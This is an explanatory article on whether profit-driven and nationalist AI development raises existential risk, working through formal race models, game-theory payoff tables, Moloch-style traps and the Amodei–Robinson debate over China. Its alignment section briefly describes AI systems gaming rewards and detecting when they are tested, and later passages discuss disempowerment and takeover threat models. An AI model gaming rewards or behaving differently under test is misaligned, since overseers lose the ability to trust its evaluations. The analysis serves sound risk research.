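# Whether AI developed under capitalist and nationalist incentives poses a distinctive existential risk

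## The claim, its terms and what it is compared with

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing programs, holding a conversation or planning research. A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems. They compete for customers and investors, while governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat AI as a source of economic and military power. Many writers argue that this setting makes a catastrophe more likely, because firms seeking profit and states seeking power will build dangerous systems sooner and with less care than other developers would. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes the argument bluntly. The essayist fears the technology less than its makers' belief in free markets and the nation.

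An existential catastrophe, as these writers use the term, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three such outcomes: all humans die, civilisation collapses beyond any chance of recovery, or people live on, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes. The paper argues that survivors of a financial crash, a regional war or even a global disaster can adapt, so an argument for existential risk has to explain both why nobody could stop the process and why nobody could recover afterwards. Much of the harm that people blame on competition in AI, such as a chatbot released before it was ready, falls well short of that standard.

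Most accounts of how AI could do such damage start from alignment, the task of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why this is hard. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training does not reveal a system's goal, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The newest systems can also frequently tell when someone is testing them. Misalignment becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might use up resources that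 people need to live, even if it had no hostility towards them.

### Three ways rivalry could raise the risk

The sentence "competition makes AI more dangerous" covers at least three causal routes, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

Rivalry may lead developers to build dangerous AI before safety research can catch up. Economists describe this kind of risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which over a year produces about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and part comes from having a powerful model in use, which adds risk every month. Safety research reduces both parts, and what researchers learn today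 also helps protect people from later, stronger models. Slower development therefore means that more is known about safety when each level of capability is reached, but also that more months are spent at each level. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only add exposure, so the argument that rivalry is dangerous because it speeds up development depends on researchers using that time well.

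Rivalry may also lower safety effort, meaning the money, computing power and time that a developer devotes to preventing harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that careful development involves testing during development, studying social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project, all of which takes time. If one company cuts back on this work to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut back too. The literature often calls this a "race to the bottom". It could reduce safety effort even if rivalry did not change when advanced AI arrives.

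Finally, profit and military aims may change what developers build, what people use it for and how likely war becomes. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The security dilemma underlies this behaviour, because steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. AI may worsen the dilemma because inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win a war. A government might also attack to stop a rival gaining a decisive lead, though Rendall and colleagues find it hard to picture a nuclear-armed state being attacked over research that still looks harmless.

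This last route does not require an accident. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI working exactly as intended could erode liberal democracy beyond recovery, just by strengthening the existing trend towards concentrated capital. On Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, that would be existential only if people lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, which is a much stronger claim than that inequality would rise.

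### "Distinctive" compared with what?

A technology may be dangerous whoever builds it, so the risk from capitalist and nationalist development is distinctive only if catastrophe is more likely under those incentives than under some alternative. Whether it is more likely depends heavily on the alternative.

A cautious AI developer with no close rival has no reason to hurry, but it still has a profit motive. Askell and colleagues reason that a company certain to be first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators make that worthwhile, which may still be less than society needs. Rendall and colleagues warn of another danger, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Such a developer might look safer than competing labs to someone worried about misaligned AI, but worse to someone worried about permanent disempowerment.

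A joint international project would remove rivalry both between firms and between states. Proposals for one often refer to the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans, early American schemes to put atomic energy under international control. Those plans failed, and a joint AI project would meet some of the same obstacles. Present arrangements may well be more dangerous than a joint project, but governments have never managed to set one up for a comparable technology.

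A third comparison is with a world that has no market but still has rival states whose armies want weapons. The Soviet Union had no capitalist firms, yet its "dead hand" system is the precedent that Rendall and colleagues cite for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Abolishing the market would therefore make little difference to someone concerned mainly with war. It may matter much more to someone concerned with the speed of AI development, because markets plausibly bring AI sooner by drawing in investment, and a planned economy might leave more time for safety research.

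The reverse case has markets but no national rivalry. Labs would still compete, but a government could restrain them without fearing that a foreign power would pull ahead. Askell and colleagues point to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies also benefit from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. If the same tools would work for AI, then weak rules, and the borders that make rules hard to enforce, are more to blame than markets themselves.

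Even within a single model, how much risk racing adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Gan models three labs competing for a prize, where speed raises a lab's chance of winning. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, against one in three when all are level. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If speed does not affect who wins the prize, the same labs take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. But if that rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47%.

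Racing adds 63, 69 or 28 percentage points of risk, depending on what it replaces. These are scenario figures, not estimates, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The equations don't require the prize to be money, so three state laboratories competing for rank and budget would race in the same way.

### Costs that fall on other people

Economists commonly use externalities to explain why competitors might take too much risk. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered the buyers, but also pedestrians and other drivers who had never dealt with the company. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out all three labs. Each lab weighs only its own third of the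 loss that its extra speed inflicts on the group, and ignores losses to everyone outside the labs.

Safety knowledge is a positive externality and often a public good, because many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily exclude others. A lab that publishes a better alignment method bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so labs acting alone will tend to produce too little of it, though they may still produce some. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states would have the same interest in spreading solutions to alignment, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

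### Two firms and the choice to cut safety

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, describes this problem precisely. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. It can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists.

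Now suppose two AI firms are competing to release a product, and the first to do so wins a market worth 100. The numbers here are invented. If both firms keep up their safety work, or both cut it, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. If only one cuts it, that firm wins four times in five, so its chance is worth 80 on average and the other firm's is worth 20. Each unsafe product costs its maker 10 in lawsuits and lost customers, and costs the other firm 10 because public distrust spreads to the whole industry. Each cell below lists Firm A's result first.

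| | Firm B keeps safety | Firm B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps safety** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **Firm A cuts safety** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B keeps safety, A gets 70 by cutting it and 50 by keeping it. If B cuts safety, A gets 30 by cutting and 10 by keeping. A therefore gains 20 by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 30, although each would have got 50 if both had kept safety. Trust does not help, because a firm completely sure that its rival would keep safety would still cut. Even if the damage to the other firm rose from 10 to 1,000, each firm would still gain 20 by cutting, because the damage it suffers does not depend on its own choice.

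The loss a firm suffers from its own unsafe product works differently. Raise that from 10 to 40 and leave everything else alone:

| | Firm B keeps safety | Firm B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps safety** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **Firm A cuts safety** | 40, 10 | 0, 0 |

Keeping safety is now better by 10 whatever the rival does, so the dilemma has disappeared even though the two firms still compete for the same market. It disappears once the loss from cutting safety exceeds 30, the amount a firm gains in expected winnings by cutting. A smaller advantage from speed would also remove the dilemma. If cutting safety raised a firm's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, the firm would gain 5 and lose 10, even with the original penalty. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneer, in which case the dilemma may never arise.

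The penalty for unsafe AI may also be too low. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the victims would not be customers. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so a disaster may cost its owners little more than a bankruptcy would.

A true catastrophe would harm the company and its rivals alike, so modelling it requires a different game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. *A* is the payoff for getting AGI first, *B* is the payoff for coming second, and *x* is the chance that a slower country still beats a faster one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *x* is 0.2 and *A* − *B* is 100, the threshold for *c* is again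 30.

A cost above the threshold leaves the two countries with two Nash equilibria, whereas it made caution the best choice for the two firms in all circumstances. Both countries may keep to the slower pace, or both may accelerate, because a country whose rival has already accelerated faces the danger anyway and may as well try to win. Trust therefore matters here. If *c* is 40, a country does better at the slower pace only when it is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, expresses the threshold as a probability: if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

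Most of the dispute since then, and much of it before, is about which of these tables is more accurate. The answer may differ by kind of harm, because customers and courts can punish the maker of a faulty product but may not survive an existential catastrophe.

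## The first formal model of an AI race, 2013 to 2016

The tables above give each side only two choices. In October 2013, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford University, published a fuller model in a short report, *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) republished the report in the journal *AI and Society*, the abstract included the caveat that the results would be useful if they persisted in more realistic models.

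### The rules of the race

The model has *n* teams. It assigns each team a capability, *c*, at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

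Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while Team B has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.2. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, so the less capable team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

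The maximum capability *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions makes up for the whole difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When *μ* is 6, it makes up for only a sixth of that difference.

### When no team knows how capable it is

In the simplest case, teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013. Research groups knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

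To find the Nash equilibrium, suppose that every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, because the team now also beats a rival that is more capable by up to *ε*, and capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width *μ*. The team's expected payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival wins. Winning therefore adds *se* to its expected payoff, and the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*.

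The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

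Checking a higher and a lower safety level shows why the teams would end up there. If both had chosen 0.8, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so it would cut. If both had chosen 0.2, the same cut would gain only 0.002 and still lose 0.005, so the team would add precautions instead. The teams keep safety well above zero because a dangerous race makes winning worth less.

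Both teams still do worse in equilibrium than if both chose total safety. Each gets an average of 0.25, whereas total safety would give each an even chance of a prize worth 1, or 0.5 on average. The more capable team wins in either case, so the two teams' cuts to safety cancel out.

Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk in this example, because *μ*/(*en*) rises to 1. Halving the number of teams or doubling *μ* would also raise this ratio to 1. Armstrong and colleagues saw little chance of changing *μ*, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour research in which carelessness brings little advantage. They had more hope of lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

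### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Now let each team know its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams choose more safety in equilibrium and still have higher scores, so a team wins only if all the others are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing gain against loss as before gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a safety level proportional to capability:

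*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, that is *x*/2. The strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the level every team chose when none knew its own capability, and every other team chooses less. A weak team has little to lose by cutting precautions, because they only matter if it wins, and it probably won't. This becomes dangerous when the other team is even weaker, because the weak team then wins with few precautions in place. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the risk of disaster is 67%. In general, the risk is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1.

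If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best team and the runner-up matters, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up must lower its own to *s* − Δ to draw level, and its expected payoff from winning would also be *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*. With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6. The runner-up could draw level by lowering its safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be 0.3 whether it won or the leader did.

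Closer races are therefore more dangerous. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the gap between them averages one-third, so at full enmity the risk is again 67%. The general formula for the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) when *μ* is greater than *e*.

The table applies these formulas to several races.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
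|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. If each team already knows its own, learning its rivals' can lower or raise the risk, depending on the race. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, full information lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a quarter of the time the leader is so far ahead that it can choose total safety and still win. A leader that knows only its own capability cannot tell when it is safe to slow down. At *μ* = 6, full information raises the risk, because two strong teams may discover that they are nearly level.

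This result was an early warning against assuming that openness always helps, but it is a weak basis for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement, but their model does not include agreements. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes chance and finds that public information is riskier than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Today's labs fall between full public information and full secrecy. Their products reveal some of their capabilities, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that their internal systems are often ahead of their public ones.

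### When five teams are safer than two

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but the last two rows of the table are an exception. When *μ* is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Individual teams do become less careful when there are more of them. In a race between two, only a team with a capability below 1.5 takes any risk, while in a race between five, any team below 3 does. But the most capable team wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the threshold. Two teams are both below 1.5 with probability (1/4)², or about 6%, and five teams are all below 3 with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. When all the teams are below the threshold, the best of five also tends to be closer to it than the best of two, and so takes less risk, on average one in six rather than one in three.

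This exception depends on what the teams know about each other and on how much skill matters. If the five teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 18.7%, because the best two of five are likely to be close in capability. If skill matters less (*μ* = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two whatever they know. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams is generally the better policy. Splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. In the cases Gan's 2026 model calculates, total risk also rises with the number of labs.

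### The older economics of patent races

Economists had been studying similar races for more than three decades. The economics site IPdigIT (2014) describes a patent race as one in which firms pursuing the same new product or process choose how much to spend on research in the hope of patenting it first. The literature began with Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 paper by Lee and Wilde. Armstrong and colleagues cite none of this work, but Gan and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) each draw on patent races as well as the 2013 model. The main addition in AI models is a disaster that hits every competitor, whereas the risk in a patent race is mostly wasted money.

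Earlier work on patent races helps explain the AI model's results. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a firm with a small head start can make its rival give up. If the follower can never become the favourite, even a tiny lead may be enough, because both firms know the follower will eventually drop out. If the follower can leapfrog the leader, for instance by making a preliminary discovery first, the firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower quits once it is far behind. The AI race with full information has the same pattern. Teams leapfrog by cutting safety, so a narrow lead is dangerous and a wide one is not.

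In patent-race models, research effort also depends heavily on the size of the winner's share. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, worked through an example with two firms, keeping the technology the same while changing the winner's share. When the winner took everything, each firm put in about twice as much research effort as would have been best for the two together. When the loser could copy the invention immediately and for free, each put in only a little over half the best amount, because it preferred to let the other do the work.

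### How much depends on the assumptions

The AI race model has a single winner, but enmity determines how much of the prize that winner keeps from the others. If rival labs can soon copy a breakthrough, or several can share the market, enmity is low and so is the pressure to cut safety. Enmity also combines motives that people debating capitalism and nationalism need to keep apart. The model would treat a firm afraid of losing customers and a government afraid of losing a war identically if they had the same value of *e*.

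The disaster is also unspecified. Bova and colleagues note that it need not be existential, as long as every firm loses everything it hoped to gain. A lesser accident would count if it led governments to ban the technology completely. A 50% risk in the model is therefore not the same as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong and colleagues also did not take any of the model's values from data.

Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so a reckless loser does no harm. This assumption matters most in close races. In the earlier example, where the gap was 0.3 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up's safety level must be 0.3, or the leader could add precautions and still win. If both teams ended up running their systems, and the dangers were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, instead of 60%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races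 become more dangerous when the loser's safety matters too. The 2013 model therefore probably understates the danger when several labs run powerful systems at once.

In the model, every unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score, which may be too pessimistic. If it took off only half a unit, the two fully hostile teams in the first example would both choose total safety. The conflict between safety and speed is an assumption, so the model cannot be evidence for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) nevertheless cites the paper among works arguing that racing sacrifices safety. In comments on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses a similar model, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability were really separate. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes, reproduces his argument that AI designed to work closely with people might need to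 be safe to be useful, and that consumers might reward ethical companies.

Teams also choose their precautions only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team gradually lowering its precautions in response to the others, but they calculate only the final level. *Racing to Ruin* points out that teams in a one-off game cannot watch what rivals do or coordinate over time. A lab in the model cannot slow down on condition that another does, or become more careful after a frightening test result. Leaving out these responses could bias the model's estimate of risk in either direction, since a team that can respond to a rival's restraint can also respond to a rival speeding up.

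Finally, the model has no customers, regulators or courts, so a team that causes a disaster suffers no more than its rivals do. Adding a penalty helps, as it did for the two firms choosing whether to cut safety. Suppose a winner whose AI causes a disaster also pays a fine worth half the prize. In the first example, with two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capability, the equilibrium safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. A fine as large as the prize removes the risk. Since courts may not survive the worst disasters, the penalty for those would have to apply to careless development before it caused harm.

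## Whether the cause is capitalism and nationalism or rivalry of any kind, 2014 to 2026

The 2013 race model does not distinguish between commercial and national rivalry. Political writers have mostly assumed that the difference matters. Some blame the pursuit of profit, some blame nations, and others think any rivals would create the same danger under any economic system. Which view is right affects policy, because laws that restrain companies would do little about a danger that comes mainly from governments.

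### Who owns the lake

In July 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander 2014), a long essay about "multipolar traps", situations that everyone involved dislikes but nobody can leave without ending up worse off. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which the demon Moloch stands for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks. Many readers take Moloch to mean capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of it but did not quite fit.

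His best-known example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. A farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so without filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. If one farmer disconnects his filter, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Disconnecting gains a farmer $299 a month however many others have already done it, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. But once more than 300 farmers have disconnected, even they earn less than the $700 each would have earned if everyone had kept their filters.

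Alexander calls this the core of his objection to libertarianism, but the trap depends on how many owners the farms have. Someone who owned 400 of the farms would gain $400 from each $300 filter, because it would protect all 400. Anyone with more than 300 farms would install filters out of self-interest. A thousand managers of state-owned farms, each promoted for his own farm's output, would pollute just as the thousand companies do.

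A single owner might still poison a village that drinks from the lake if the villagers could not sue or take their business elsewhere. Rivalry explains the harm that competitors do to one another, but people in charge who answer only for profit or output can harm outsiders even without rivals. AI could involve both kinds of harm, and merging the labs would help mainly with the first.

Alexander's other examples include arms races, which can happen without a market. In a passage quoted in *Book Notes*, he says that large countries spend 5% to 30% of their budgets on defence, and that in peacetime this only drains money from other uses.

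*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander's traps assume completely selfish people, and that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in the fish farm example, where a farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers a total of $999. He would keep it connected only if he cared about their losses at least 30% as much as his own. Extinction is a far bigger loss, so a little concern for others ought to have more effect. But it may have very little if a developer believes that a rival will build the same system a few months later anyway.

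### Companies as the runaway machine

Three years later, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang blamed capitalism. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's scenario of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because they already worked for companies that behaved that way. In extracts reproduced in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he describes corporations as machines that lack insight, the ability most adults have to stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Their managers presumably have this ability, but capitalism "doesn't reward them for using it".

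Chiang doubted that superintelligence was a real threat and worried much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. His argument therefore supports the claim that capitalism makes AI dangerous, but not that the danger is existential.

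Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted much of the comparison between companies and future AI systems, agreeing that both might pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has little incentive to act on this. However, Alexander objected to dismissing AI risk because of the resemblance. He argued that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He also noted that the theory of AI risk came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

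Several of his readers thought he had missed the more useful half of Chiang's essay. If companies do pursue money without reflection, that is a reason to worry about them building a technology that might be hard to control.

An economist's reply, *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), questioned whether companies are so unrestrained. Competition authorities watch large technology companies closely, which limits how far those companies can use their power. Chiang had complained that Facebook didn't sell a version without advertising. The economist suggested that users would probably pay less for one than advertisers already paid, which makes Facebook look like an ordinary business weighing costs and revenue. Companies also rely on staff who can object or resign, and this restraint would weaken if AI did their work.

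### A market failure that governments may not fix

James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, takes the danger of superintelligence much more seriously than Chiang. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he argues that AI combines almost everything that makes an externality hard to deal with. A noisy bakery can pay its neighbours or give them free bread. If it pollutes a whole city's air, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city government can set limits and measure the results. Pollution that affects the whole world requires agreement between countries, and if the damage comes much later than the benefits, politicians have little reason to act. Miller considers AI risk even harder to deal with, because people disagree about whether it exists and most politicians do not understand it.

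Miller describes how people could keep building AI even if they all believed it was leading to extinction. A company expects a rival to overtake it if it slows down. An engineer who considers resigning expects the company to hire someone nearly as good, so resigning would achieve little. One reader replied that this excuse does not work for a chief executive, who can move the company's money and staff from making AI more capable to making it safer.

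Much of Miller's argument is about government. Countries struggle to agree on global pollution because no authority is above them, and politicians who expect to leave office soon can neglect long-term harms under any economic system. If a world government could tax dangerous AI as easily as a city can fine a polluter, Miller's objection to markets would be much weaker.

As a remedy, he suggests letting AI companies collude, which competition law normally forbids. That would be like giving the fish farms a single owner. He admits that the companies might become too powerful and could even use that power to take over the world. Other readers doubted that collusion would last, since each company would gain by breaking the agreement. They didn't expect governments to do much better, because the nuclear powers had failed to cut their arsenals below the level needed to destroy one another.

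In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) makes the socialist case that companies seeking the highest profit will impose risks on people who never agreed to them. He ends by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity". A Google researcher told him that big companies were in such a rush for market share that they saw safety as "a kind of silly distraction". Nearly 30,000 researchers attended a single AI conference in 2021, while a September 2022 estimate put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at only 400.

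Those numbers are old, but they support the charge that the industry neglected safety. We can't tell from them what a different economic system would have done. Lovely also mentions a motive other than money, the glory of creating a superintelligence, which some scientists might pursue just as eagerly in a state laboratory.

### Amodei and Robinson on China

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. He argues that stopping or even greatly slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". If one company holds back, he writes, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. In September 2026, however, he called for a slowdown himself.

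Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He puts China first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Even a dictator now needs people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit on a dictator's power at home, and might also let one country overpower the rest. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, the leading country might become very hard to catch.

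He proposes denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, while supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democracies. He would ban some uses outright, including domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. A lead of a few years would give democracies a "buffer" that they could use to build AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards would restrain the race among their own companies.

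Nathan Robinson attacked free markets and nationalism in a reply to Amodei in Current Affairs. He challenges the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. He argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, whereas other countries should ask whether it threatens people beyond its borders. By that standard he considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. He also dislikes Amodei's earlier proposal for an "entente" of democracies, associating the word with the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War.

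Robinson's distinction exposes a gap in Amodei's argument, because a government can repress its own citizens without wanting to conquer anyone. But Amodei is worried about what a country could do with a decisive lead, whatever its past behaviour. China's better record abroad may partly reflect its weaker armed forces, in which case it is less useful evidence of how China would use overwhelming power. The same reasoning makes an American monopoly look worse, since the United States has often used force with much less power than superintelligence might provide. Amodei partly accepts this when he compares armed democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body.

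Robinson is less fair to Amodei on capitalism. He says Amodei wants to address inequality by having the rich give their money away. Amodei does call for philanthropy as a large part of the answer, but in the same essay he argues for progressive taxes and says the economic problem will ultimately require government intervention. He also favours laws that force AI companies to disclose more about risks, followed by stricter rules once the dangers are clearer.

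The two men agree that money makes AI hard to restrain. Amodei calls AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year and describes the difficulty of imposing any restraint on it as a trap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this his bleakest passage. Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected the chip controls and regulation he proposed.

Treating capitalism and nationalism as one cause also hides conflicts between them, such as the one over chip sales. A chipmaker earns more by selling to both sides, while a nationalist government would rather keep the chips at home. If the sales go ahead, China's labs catch up, and the 2013 model predicts that a closer race is more dangerous. If the government blocks them, profit matters less, but hostility between the two countries may grow.

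### Competition with no finish line

In the race models, somebody wins. A different argument, based on the theory of evolution, is that competition would be dangerous even if the race never ended, because companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may grow faster than those that keep people involved.

Suppose that in a hypothetical industry, 99% of the business belongs to companies where a person approves every important decision, and 1% belongs to companies that leave those decisions to AI. If the first group grows by 5% a year and the second by 50%, the automated companies become the larger group within 13 years and hold 93% of the industry after 20, even if no cautious company changes its mind. The speed depends heavily on the size of the growth advantage. If the automated companies grow by only 15% a year, they need about half a century to catch up, which gives governments far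 longer to respond.

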